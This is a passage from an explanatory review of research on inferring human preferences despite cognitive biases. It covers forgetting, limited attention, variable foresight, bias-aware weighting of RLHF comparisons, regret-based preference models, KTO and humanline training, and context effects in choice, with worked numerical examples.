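In the lunch example, an agent may start with a false belief but then updates it correctly. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) modelled people whose beliefs become inaccurate over time because they forget. Someone looking for a mislaid phone may check several unlikely rooms, a search that would make sense if their memory of the day were accurate.

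The agent keeps an internal record of what it has seen and done, and parts of that record change at random over time, at a rate set by a memory parameter. At each step the agent applies Bayes' rule to the corrupted record and acts well given the resulting belief. If a memory changes, the agent has to recompute its belief from the whole record instead of just updating its previous belief with the latest observation.

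To infer the memory parameter, an observer would in principle have to consider every possible corrupted record. The computation required grows in proportion to |S|^t × t!, where |S| is the number of states and t the number of steps. With 20 states and 10 steps, that is about 4 × 10^19. Zhu and colleagues instead use particle filtering, which tracks a limited sample of possible memories and gives more weight to those that would have led to the observed action. With 20 candidate memory parameters and 100 sampled memories for each, the corresponding figure is 400,000.

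The method was tested on simulated agents in a T-shaped maze. The agent sees an object near the start and has to remember it to choose the correct arm at the far end. The method recovered the memory parameter from fewer than 100 observed steps. An assistant could use such an estimate to decide whether a user needs a small reminder or direct advice. However, the method estimates what the agent remembers and believes, not what it wants, and the observer already knows the layout of the maze and the general form of the forgetting.

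### Limited attention while driving

People also plan badly when they leave something out of account. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, modelled a driver who plans with a simplified picture of the road that contains only some of the objects on it. The driver tends to choose a picture that leads to good driving and contains few objects, but may also have a habit of noticing or ignoring certain things. The probability of picture C is

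P(C) ∝ e^(V(C) − |C| + H(C))

V(C) is the reward the driver actually gets by planning with C, |C| is the number of objects in C, and H(C) is the habit. For example, a negative weight on ice makes pictures that include ice less likely.

Suppose noticing a patch of ice raises the expected reward by 8. Subtracting 1 for the effort leaves a total of 7, and the driver notices the ice more than 99.9% of the time. A habit of −10 lowers the total to −3, and the driver notices the ice about 5% of the time. Now suppose noticing a parked car raises the expected reward by 60. Even a habit of −50 leaves a total of 9 after the effort is subtracted, so the driver almost always notices the car and the habit hardly affects the driving.

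Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits on a small grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars, then estimated each driver's habits from 125 trips. They recovered the weights for ice and cones well but those for parked cars less accurately, because attention to a serious hazard tends to override the habit.

The researchers also tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, without the attention term, could explain 100 trips by a driver who habitually ignored ice. They let it adjust the noise and the discount rate and add a bonus for driving on ice, so it could treat the driver as someone who enjoys ice. The fitted driver still mostly visited one of two icy patches that the original driver had visited about equally, and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The researchers chose this scene to demonstrate that such a failure is possible, so the result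 doesn't show how often it happens.

In a more realistic test, Banerjee and colleagues used ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. The cars around the driver followed their recorded human paths, but the driver was again simulated. The method needed about 12 minutes of driving from each of 215 simulated drivers to recover their attention habits. The researchers supplied the driver's reward in advance, so these tests show that attention habits can be inferred from behaviour when the observer already knows what the driver wants. They don't show that the method can infer the habits and the reward together.

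### Foresight that changes with the situation

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) infers an unknown reward from human data. It treats people as departing from rationality by planning short-sightedly, and the distance they look ahead varies from moment to moment. The model trains several planners that share one reward function but add up rewards over different numbers of steps. Another component then learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation.

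The data come from two computer tasks in which 52 people crossed a busy road on foot and 47 people overtook cars on a highway. Kim and colleagues held back some episodes and measured how often participants took the action to which each model assigned the highest probability.

| Model | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning, with no limit on foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
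| One fixed planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of depths that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Limiting foresight accounts for most of the improvement in the road-crossing task, while letting foresight vary with the situation matters more in the highway task. Direct imitation predicts best in both tasks, but it does not estimate what the participants wanted.

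The inferred reward changed less than the predictions. The rewards from the new model and the standard one had an average correlation of 0.75 for the road crossing and 0.86 for the highway. Two runs of the new model with different random starting points correlated only slightly more, at about 0.80 and 0.87. Either model would therefore have led to much the same conclusions about the participants' preferences.

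The inferred reward does appear to reflect something other than what participants did most often. Kim and colleagues divided the road-crossing situations into ten groups by position and by how close the cars were. In all ten groups the inferred reward favoured stepping forward over standing still, although participants stood still more often in six of them. This suggests that they wanted to cross and waited because of the traffic.

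The link between inferred foresight and personality is weaker. People with higher anxiety scores had less variable foresight, but this correlation (−0.30) was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for task performance. On the highway, impulsive people changed their planning depth more when a car was close ahead. But that measure varied a lot between training runs, so it would be a poor basis for judging an individual.

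Another way to check an inferred preference is to see whether it predicts behaviour in a different setting. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tried this with language models instead of people. The models played three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good, such as sharing a limited resource. Each played under instructions that described one of 24 sets of priorities. The researchers estimated the weight each player gave to its own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment. At the same time, they estimated discounting, failure to look beyond the next step, a tendency to repeat the last action, and random lapses.

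A hybrid model fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others, whereas preferences estimated from standard questionnaires and simple allocation tasks did not do so consistently. The inferred priorities also broadly matched the instructions, a partial check on accuracy that human studies usually lack. The experiment does not establish whether the same would hold for people.

### People who are still finding out what they like

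All these models assume that the person already knows how good each outcome would be for them. But someone new to a film service may watch a bit of everything before settling on thrillers, and a recommender that treats those early choices as evidence of taste will misjudge what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer could prove about such a person's preferences. Their work is mathematical and uses no behavioural data.

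The first case is a "no-regret" learner. Regret is the total reward the person would have received by always taking the best option, minus what they received. A no-regret learner's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero, so they eventually choose almost as well as possible. An observer can find this person's favourite option by assuming it is whatever they chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total regret from following that guess is at most 1 more than the learner's own.

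If a person always makes the same choice, an observer cannot learn how much they like the alternatives. A viewer who picks a thriller every evening from the start may love thrillers and dislike everything else, or may like all films equally and never bother to change. Both explanations fit the viewer's choices over any number of evenings, so no method can reliably choose between them.

A noisier learner reveals more. Suppose the person follows the noisy-rationality rule with a known β, using estimates of their own tastes that improve over time. The observer can then read the difference in utility between two options from how often the person chooses them:

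u(A) − u(B) = (1/β) × ln(share of A / share of B)

Suppose β is 1 and the viewer samples thrillers, comedies and documentaries equally for 30 films, then settles into choosing them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The true difference between thrillers and comedies is ln 2, or 0.69. After 30 films, the observer's estimate of this difference is zero. If the later choices match those percentages exactly, the estimate is 0.64 after 300 films and 0.69 after 3,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks this way in general, as long as the person learns fast enough. The guarantee is weaker for options the person rarely chooses.

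The improvement is possible because mistakes from inexperience fade, unlike the smoker's cravings. It also depends on the person still choosing second-best options at a rate that reflects how good they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this is an unrealistic account of human limits, since a perfectly noisy-rational chooser must first know the exact value of every option.

### Small worlds, long computations and a fixed list of biases

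The settings in this research are small. Alice chooses among a few restaurants, the simulated drivers in the Waymo scenes attend to only one other vehicle at a time, and the people in Kim and colleagues' study played simple computer games. One reason is the amount of computation that inference requires. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the learner has to solve the person's planning problem again for each candidate reward. In one common method, the number of operations in each pass is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

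A pass over a street map with 100 squares and four directions of movement takes about 40,000 operations. If each of ten restaurants may be open or closed, there are 102,400 states, and a pass takes about 42 billion operations unless the problem's structure allows shortcuts. A hybrid multiplies this work because it must also account for biases and beliefs. With six unknowns and ten possible values for each, there are a million candidate agents. Approximation reduces the work, but Kim and colleagues' model still took 4.0 to 4.4 times as much computing time per training round as the standard one.

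Large-scale inference is possible with a simpler model of the person. Rawat and Rust describe a 360-million-parameter Google Maps model of route preferences, fitted to 110 million trips. Kim and colleagues note that it uses the same fixed planning horizon for everyone.

The model depends on biases that the modeller chose in advance, and more computing power would not change that. In the first lunch experiment, people considered the possibility that Alice wanted variety or Beth enjoyed a long walk, but Evans and colleagues' model has no parameter for either. If one of those explanations were true, the program would still divide its probability among temptation, false belief, restaurant preferences and noise, and it might infer a strong craving in someone who simply enjoyed the walk. Some researchers try to learn the bias from data instead of specifying it, but theorists have proved that many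 different pairings of preference and bias can fit the same behaviour.

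## Allowing for bias in the comparisons that train AI models

Annotators help train language models by marking which of two answers is better. Engineers usually interpret these comparisons using noisy rationality with a single fixed β, which does not allow for errors that consistently favour one kind of answer.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised a problem that produces such an error. People read about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, although it cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If annotators compared these two statements as answers from a language model, the reward model would learn to score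 the fallacious answer higher.

Some researchers respond to bias by giving suspect comparisons less weight, and others by changing the assumption about what people are comparing. A third approach builds a model of human perception into the training objective, which can reinforce the errors that the first approach is meant to remove.

### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let β vary from one comparison to the next. A separate language model acts as a judge. It receives the question, both answers and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The rationality parameter for that comparison is then

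β = logistic(k(θ − D))

Here θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k sets how sharply β falls around it. On the larger of their two datasets, Horter and colleagues used k = 30 and θ = 0.40. These values make the formula work almost like a switch, since β falls from about 0.9 to about 0.1 as D rises from 0.33 to 0.47.

Suppose four annotators compare the two answers about Linda, and three of them choose the fallacy. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to reduce the sum, over all four comparisons, of

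−ln logistic(β × (score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer))

If both answers start with the same score, each comparison pushes the score difference towards the chosen answer with a strength of β/2. With β fixed at 1, the three biased comparisons push with a total strength of 1.5 and the sound one with 0.5, so the fallacious answer gains. Any other positive fixed β would scale both totals equally, so the same answer would gain. If the judge's estimates instead give the biased comparisons a β of 0.1 and the sound one a β of 0.9, the totals are 0.15 and 0.45, and the first training step favours the sound answer. Training on these comparisons alone would settle with the sound answer 1.68 points ahead, whereas with β at 1 it would settle 1.10 points behind.

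No value of β could have corrected the learner's mistake in the smoker example, but here β depends on which answer the annotator chose, so the judge supplies the direction of the correction. The formula therefore no longer describes how people choose. When the sound answer is 1.68 points ahead, the formula gives an 82% chance that an annotator picks it and a 46% chance that they pick the fallacy, which add up to more than 100%. In this method, β measures how far to trust a comparison.

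Horter and colleagues tested whether the weight β has to depend on which answer the annotator chose. On their smaller dataset, a model trained with β based only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias gave the correct answer 9.4% of the time, about the same as with a fixed β. When β was based on the chosen answer, the model was correct 54.6% of the time. Lowering the weight of every answer to a question likely to provoke a bias also discounts the judgement of annotators who avoided the bias.

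The larger dataset, CogBias, has about 29,000 multiple-choice cases covering 29 biases. The researchers reduced each case to one sound and one biased answer, and simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to fine-tune a language model with 7 billion parameters. The resulting model chose the sound answer in 67.6% of test cases, compared with 42.4% before fine-tuning and about 1.7% after fine-tuning with a fixed β. When the labels favoured the biased answer five to one, it still reached 53.5%. Its score on a separate test of truthfulness did not change significantly.

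The smaller dataset, BRU, has 205 questions on eight biases. The adjusted model answered 49.2% correctly, compared with 9% to 10% with a fixed β. It also scored 8.3 percentage points higher than the untrained model, but the test had only 21 questions and that difference was not statistically significant.

The 1.7% figure is unsurprising, since a model trained on labels that mostly favour the wrong answer will learn to give the wrong answer. The comparison with the untrained model is more informative, but it doesn't show how much the simulated human labels contributed. The judge identified the biased answer in 82.2% of pairs on the CogBias validation set, better than the trained model's 67.6% on the test set. Training directly on the judge's picks might therefore have worked at least as well, but the experiments didn't test this. They also involved no human annotators, whose mistakes would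 be mixed with differences in taste and honest disagreement.

### When the judge makes the same mistake

The judge's 82.2% accuracy depended on labelled examples. For CogBias, Horter and colleagues used a small language model as the judge and asked it which of two answers was more biased. They asked twice, with the order swapped, because such judges can favour an answer for its position. For some biases, the judge still tended to rate the less biased answer as more biased. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to identify where this happened, then reversed the judge's scores for those biases. A stronger judge, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, was 98.0% accurate on BRU without this step.

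Without the correction, if the judge got the Linda problem wrong, the three biased comparisons would get a β of 0.9 and the sound one a β of 0.1. The pushes would be 1.35 towards the fallacy and 0.05 away from it, a ratio of 27 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 under a fixed β. This could realistically happen because, as Horter and colleagues themselves note, language models tend to acquire human biases from their training.

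To test how much error the method tolerates, the researchers added random noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. They calculated that the changes in β would still do more good than harm on average. Unlike random noise, however, a shared bias would affect most comparisons of the same kind in the same direction.

The results for individual biases are a better guide than the 67.6% average, which combines biases that the method almost eliminated with others that it left in place. For the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the share of sound answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four on which it was less than 55% accurate, the share was at most 1 point higher. Horter and colleagues point out that a poor judge did not make things worse, but the share averaged only 1.7% with a fixed β, so it had little room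 to fall.

Labelled examples are easy to produce for the Linda problem because it has a right answer. When annotators compare two essays or two pieces of personal advice, someone must first decide which preferences are biased. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overriding people's explicit choices risks being paternalistic.

### What people compare when they compare two courses of action

Discounting leaves in place the assumption that annotators try to choose the option with the higher reward. That assumption is less clear when the options are courses of action with several steps, such as two short clips of a robot moving. The usual model adds up the rewards within each clip, and assumes that people tend to prefer the larger sum. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people look at the quality of the decisions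 instead. In their model people prefer the clip with less regret, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the highest total reward obtainable from a given position onwards. The probability of preferring clip 1 is logistic(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1).

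In a hypothetical delivery game, each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the destination adds 50. The vehicle starts five moves from the destination, so V(start) is 45. In one clip it makes two moves towards the destination, scoring −2 and ending in a position worth 47. In the other it makes two moves away and picks up a coin, scoring −1 and ending in a position worth 43.

The clip with the coin has the higher sum, so the usual model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time. But its regret is 45 − (−1 + 43) = 3, while the direct route's is 45 − (−2 + 47) = 0, so the regret model predicts that people will prefer the direct route 95% of the time. If they do, a learner that assumes summed reward has to attribute their preference to something in the two clips, and might infer that they dislike coins.

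Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited comparisons generated by regret are always enough to recover a reward function that leads to the right behaviour, while unlimited comparisons generated by summed reward may not be. For example, suppose each move has a reward of -1, so the best behaviour is to reach the goal quickly. If a learner adds 2 to the reward for every move, all clips of equal length gain the same amount, so the summed-reward model predicts the same comparisons as before. But each move now has a reward of +1, so the best behaviour is to avoid the goal forever.

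Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by asking participants recruited online to compare clips from a delivery game of this kind. The regret model predicted their choices better, and the rewards learned with it tended to produce better driving. But it assumes that annotators can recognise good decisions, and Knox and colleagues note that this is less likely when people lack expertise. For example, a chess novice may see that a player captures a queen in one clip but miss that the same play loses the game.

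### Training annotators to fit the model

If people don't answer as a model assumes, researchers can also try to change how they answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to move participants' answers towards either summed reward or regret. Because they had first taught every participant how the delivery game awarded points, the researchers knew what the participants were supposed to want.

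In one experiment, participants saw each clip's summed reward or regret on the screen. Real projects could not do this, since they don't know the reward in advance. In another, participants learned to calculate either reward or regret and then compared clips in the same game or a different one. The last experiment changed only the question, asking participants which path had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making" instead of which they preferred.

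| Change | Intended model | Did answers move towards it? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity shown on screen | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| Quantity shown on screen | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Summed reward | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, different game | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| Training, different game | Regret | No clear change | Yes |
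| Question wording | Summed reward | Slightly | Yes |
| Question wording | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

The groups that received training or a new question had only 9 or 10 people each, and the researchers judged the last column from graphs without a statistical test. Participants who learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating when they moved to a different game. Untrained participants were already closer to regret than to summed reward, which left less room for improvement.

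When people learned to use summed reward in the same game, their answers matched the model better, but the reward inferred from those answers got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying a reward with the summed-reward model. Getting people to answer as a model assumes is of limited use if their answers don't contain enough information to identify the reward.

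The effect of wording was also hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked people which path they would "prefer to start with". The researchers wanted people to consider where each path had ended up, but the only significant shift was towards judging the quality of the decisions.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. Their experiments can't test whether that is possible for someone's own values, because the participants' goal was a score the researchers assigned. For language models, the choice between summed reward and regret matters less now, since most training treats a whole answer as a single step. It would matter more for training on long conversations or tasks.

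### A training objective based on prospect theory

In *KTO* (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) use psychology at a later stage, when the language model itself learns from the labels. People only have to label each answer good or bad, rather than compare it with another answer.

KTO treats a change in the model as a gain or a loss. For each answer, let r be the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under a reference model, usually the version from before this training. If training has doubled the probability, r is ln 2, or 0.69. The reference point z₀ is roughly the average value of r across the model's own answers. The value of an answer is then

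λ_good × logistic(c(r − z₀)) if its label is good, and λ_bad × logistic(c(z₀ − r)) if its label is bad

Training increases the total value by making good answers more probable and bad answers less probable. The constant c sets how quickly the value levels off, and the two λs set how much good and bad labels count. Because the logistic curve is steepest in the middle, an answer has the most influence when r is close to z₀. When c(r − z₀) is 4 or −4, an answer's influence is about a fourteenth of the maximum.

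Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that applies the logistic rule to pairs of answers without a separate reward model. KTO did as well or better on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one experiment, replacing DPO with KTO raised the score on a set of mathematics problems from 40.0% to 53.5%. In another, human evaluators preferred the KTO model's answer to a reference answer in 72.9% of 214 comparisons, against 62.1% for DPO. The conclusion depended on the judge, because with GPT-4 judging, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 agreed with individual human judgements only about two-thirds of the time.

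These results show that KTO is a useful training method, but they are weak evidence that it captures human perception. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced prospect theory's value function with the logistic curve because the original was numerically unstable. By default they set both λs to 1, which removes loss aversion. After allowing for unequal numbers of good and bad labels, they generally recommend giving good labels equal or greater weight, whereas loss aversion would give more weight to bad ones. KTO therefore keeps mainly the reference point and the S-shaped curve from prospect theory. Both improved test scores, but a higher score in mathematics doesn't establish that people perceive text this way. The researchers themselves say that a value function for money gambles is "almost certainly different" from the one people apply to text.

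Other researchers have adapted the approach to tasks where human perception is not the main concern. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to improve factual accuracy, and *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) derives a related objective for controlling continuous movement safely.

### Adding distorted probabilities

KTO leaves out probability weighting, on the grounds that people never see the full range of answers a model could give. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, put it back to explain why online training usually gives better results than offline training. Online methods train a model on answers it has just produced, while offline methods use a fixed collection, often written by other models. But online training takes much longer.

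Liu and colleagues suggest that training works best when answers appear about as often as people expect the model to produce them. Fresh answers from the model being trained come closer to this than old answers from other models, but they still don't match exactly because people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. They proved that clipping, a standard safeguard that limits the effect of large changes in a word's probability, is a special case of sampling answers according to such distorted probabilities.

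The "humanline" method makes two changes to an existing training objective. It regularly replaces the reference model with a recent version of the model being trained, so the standard of comparison moves as the model improves. It also clips the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each word or word fragment before calculating the training loss. In the main experiments, the limits were 0.22 and 4.48.

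In instruction-following tests, an online model's win rate against a stronger model was 1.3 to 1.6 times that of an offline one. The humanline changes closed this gap using the offline data, as long as the original model already assigned reasonably high probability to the answers in that data. For one objective, humanline training was more than six times faster than online training. On mathematics problems, a humanline model that collected new answers 64 times less often than an online model reached the same 59.3% accuracy.

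Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, and without that step the results were as poor as those from ordinary offline training. Clipping, the part that represents distorted probabilities, closed the remaining gap. Liu and colleagues assumed that the distortion has the same shape for a model's answers as for money gambles. They did not measure how people perceive the answers, which they consider impractical with so many possible outputs. The method also succeeded in mathematics, where a program can check the answer, which suggests that at least some of the benefit comes from more effective training and has little to do with human perception.

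### Fitting a perception or correcting it

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker used prospect theory to remove distortions from a patient's answers before giving advice. KTO and humanline use the same theory to make a model give answers that people perceive as more valuable, whether or not that perception is accurate.

Ethayarajh and colleagues use comparisons in KTO by labelling the chosen answer good and the rejected one bad. In the Linda example, this gives the fallacy three good labels and one bad, and the sound answer one good and three bad. Every label has an equally strong effect at the start of training, so the fallacy becomes more probable and the sound answer less so. They proved that, when two answers have conflicting labels and both λs are equal, KTO's updates favour the majority's choice. They present this as an advantage over DPO, which can leave the minority's choice more probable.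 It is an advantage if the minority labels are random slips, but in the Linda example the minority is right. Ethayarajh and colleagues also warn that favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness and could make people's preferences more alike.

Engineers could combine KTO with a judge like the one Horter and colleagues used by letting KTO's λs vary from label to label. Suppose labels from the three biased comparisons had a weight of 0.1 and those from the sound comparison 0.9. The net push on the fallacy would be 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, and the push on the sound answer would be +0.6, so training would start by favouring the sound answer. That reversal would come entirely from the judge's estimates, since KTO's value function doesn't distinguish biased labels from sound ones.

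## Models built from heuristics and limited attention

Most of the corrections so far start with the textbook model of rational choice and add a distortion, such as loss aversion or craving. Other models describe the steps by which people decide, and departures from rational choice follow from those steps. One approach assumes that people perceive their options imprecisely and choose as well as they can given that. Another assumes that people simplify each feature of an option before adding them up. Both are hybrid preference models because they give every option a latent score, but it is less obvious which part of the model is the preference and which is the bias.

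### How a third option changes a choice

Suppose phone A costs $300 and has 128 GB of storage, while phone B costs $500 and has 256 GB. When a shop sells only these two, 60% of shoppers buy A. The invented figures below illustrate how adding a different third phone produces each of the three best-known context effects.

| Third phone | Effect | Buy A | Buy B | Buy the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
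| None | | 60% | 40% | |
| $550, 240 GB | Attraction | 45% | 53% | 2% |
| $800, 512 GB | Compromise | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| $510, 260 GB | Similarity | 56% | 22% | 22% |

The $550 phone works like phone C in the opening example, because B is cheaper and roomier. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) calls such an option a decoy and calls the shift towards B the attraction effect. In the compromise effect, the third phone makes B the middle option, and B becomes more popular as a result. In the similarity effect, a near-copy of B takes most of its buyers from B.

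Luce's axiom requires the odds of A against B to stay at 60 to 40 in every row. The attraction and compromise rows are especially hard to explain, because B's share grows when a new phone is added. If shoppers' utilities do not depend on what else is on sale, a new phone can only take buyers from the old ones, however much those utilities fluctuate. The similarity effect is easier to explain, because a random utility model can produce it if a shopper's utilities for B and its near-copy rise and fall together.

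*Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model of Preferential Choice* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that context effects also occur outside shopping, in gambling tasks, in perceptual judgements, and even in jays and honeybees.

### Choosing well with a blurred view

In 2016 the cognitive scientist Andrew Howes and his colleagues argued that stable preferences could produce context effects, from which some researchers have concluded that people have no stable preferences. Their argument uses computational rationality, the theory that people behave as well as their limited perception and thinking allow. In this theory, errors enter when a person perceives the options, rather than at the moment of choice as in noisy rationality, and the person takes these errors into account when choosing. Resource rationality, a closely related idea, treats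 thinking as the best use of limited computing resources.

A simplified calculation shows why a decoy can then matter. Suppose a shopper can see which phone is better on price and which on storage, but not by how much. Each attribute has a score between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and a phone's utility is the sum of its two scores. The better of two random scores averages 2/3 and the worse averages 1/3. A and B are each better on one attribute, so each has an expected utility of 1.

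With the $550 decoy added, the best, middle and worst of three scores average 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A is best on price and worst on storage, so its expected utility is still 1. B is in the middle on price and best on storage, which gives it 1.25. The decoy gets 0.75. Suppose the shopper has also made a rough estimate of each phone's overall worth, 1.1 for A and 1 for B, and gives this estimate the same weight as the comparisons. Averaging the two puts A ahead by 1.05 to 1 without the decoy, but B ahead by 1.125 to 1.05 with it. The shopper's choice changes because the comparisons with the decoy are evidence in favour of B, even though the shopper's tastes have stayed the same.

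The $800 phone does not help B in this calculation. B is in the middle on both attributes and each of its rivals is best on one and worst on the other, so all three have an expected utility of 1. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) similarly proves that a rule that adds up an option's weighted ranks on its attributes can produce the attraction effect but never the compromise effect. B cannot beat both rivals under this rule, because it would need storage to have the greater weight to beat A and price to have the greater weight to beat the $800 phone.

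A utility function that multiplies attributes avoids the tie, as when a gamble's expected payoff is the chance of winning times the prize. A gamble that ranks in the middle on both has an expected score of 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.25, while one that ranks best on one and worst on the other has an expected score of 3/4 × 1/4, or about 0.19. Someone who can only rank the chances and the prizes therefore does best by choosing the middle gamble.

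### Learning the utility behind blurred choices

De Peuter and colleagues adapted the model that Howes and his colleagues had built so that a learner could infer preferences with it. The person has a latent utility function with weights on the attributes, which the learner does not know. The person cannot see the options exactly and relies on two kinds of evidence:

- a noisy estimate of each option's utility, drawn from a bell curve centred on the true value
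- a comparison of every pair of options on each attribute, with the verdict "lower", "higher" or "equal". Differences below a set tolerance count as equal, and with a small probability the verdict is random.

The person chooses the option with the highest expected utility given all of this evidence.

The tolerance matters for distinguishing similarity from compromise. The $800 and $510 phones both cost more than B and have more storage, so exact comparisons would give the same results for each. With a tolerance of $50 and 20 GB, the shopper treats the $510 phone as equal to B on both attributes.

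The learner observes only the options and the choice. To calculate the probability of a choice under candidate weights, it must average over all the evidence the person might have received. For each possible set of evidence, it must also average over all the options that could have produced it. Neither average is practical to compute exactly, so De Peuter and colleagues trained two neural networks on simulated examples as a surrogate, or fast approximation.

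The first network learns to predict true utilities from noisy evidence. Its training penalises squared errors, so its ideal output is the expected utility that the person calculates. When De Peuter and colleagues tested it on gambles, it ranked three options in the same order as the original, slower calculation 92% of the time. The second network, which they call CRCS, learns how often a person with given weights and noise levels would choose each option. A learner can then search for the weights that best explain a set of choices.

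De Peuter and colleagues compared CRCS with Bradley–Terry and two other models. One represents limited attention by basing utility only on the attributes that vary most among the options. The other, the linear context logit (LCL), learns from data how the options' average attributes change the weight given to each attribute. For example, shoppers might care less about price when the phones on display are expensive. The researchers also added LCL's changing weights to CRCS and called the combination LC-CRCS.

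The table converts their results into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the option people chose, in choices not used to fit the models. It omits the limited-attention model, whose results were almost identical to Bradley–Terry's.

| Task | Random guessing | Bradley–Terry | LCL | CRCS | LC-CRCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of three hotels | 33.3% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 41.4% | 41.4% |
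| Pick the more compact of two voting districts | 50.0% | 52.8% | 54.1% | 53.4% | 54.3% |
| Choose one of six alternative-fuel cars | 16.7% | 20.3% | 21.0% | 20.7% | 20.4% |
| Pick the best value of three rental properties | 33.3% | 53.3% | 54.2% | 54.2% | 54.6% |

LC-CRCS predicted significantly better than the three older models on hotels, districts and properties, although its advantage over Bradley–Terry was at most 2.5 percentage points. LCL did best on cars, where De Peuter and colleagues suspect they had too few sets to train the first network properly.

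The difference was larger for the inferred utility itself. In the study of voting districts, small groups of people had also ranked six sets of districts by compactness. De Peuter and colleagues measured how well the inferred utilities reproduced those rankings, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. CRCS scored 0.62 and LC-CRCS 0.53, against 0.29 for LCL and 0.16 for Bradley–Terry. LCL recovered a worse utility function than CRCS, even though it had predicted the district choices better.

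However, CRCS achieved that score only after the researchers restricted its noise settings. Without restrictions, CRCS scored −0.17 and LCL −0.36, both worse than Bradley–Terry. They suggest that participants had different ideas of compactness, and that a model with one shared utility function fitted these differences as context effects. They therefore restricted CRCS to settings with few errors in the comparisons and a lot of noise in the utility estimates. They tuned these restrictions on one of the six rankings, which they also included in the final score. The unrestricted model could have fitted the same settings but fitted others, so the choices alone would not have led the learner to the better utility function.

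The built-in psychology is more clearly useful when data are scarce. In the property task, each participant had answered between 530 and 1,060 questions. De Peuter and colleagues simulated an interview with each of 75 participants by selecting 25 of those questions one at a time and revealing the recorded answer to each. After every question, CRCS and LC-CRCS predicted the remaining answers significantly better than the other models. LCL can learn some of the same context effects, but it needs more examples.

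They also tried CRCS on three design problems: the front of a car, a drainage network and the steps for making a chemical. In the first two, about ten questions were enough for good recommendations. The designers were simulated and made their choices according to CRCS, so these tests show only that the method works when its account of human choice is correct.

### Measuring context effects without explaining them

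*Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) presents a purely statistical model that estimates how much each option raises or lowers the utility of every other, without modelling perception. With 20 options, the model has 379 free parameters, compared with 19 for ordinary noisy rationality and more than nine million for a model that allows any pattern of choice from any set.

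*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea with a neural network that uses the options' features. The network can also represent the joint influence of several options, and its designers can limit how many interact at once. In the phone example, attraction is a positive effect of the decoy on B, and similarity is a negative effect of the near-copy on B. Compromise is a positive effect that appears only when A and the $800 phone are both present.

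DeepHalo predicted choices better than the standard logit model on a dataset of more than 81,000 travel choices in London. It gave the chosen mode of transport a typical probability of 53%, compared with 42% for the logit model. But a neural model without context effects reached 51%, so most of the improvement came from representing people's tastes more flexibly. On a smaller dataset of shopping trips around San Francisco, limiting DeepHalo to low-order interactions made almost no difference to the fit.

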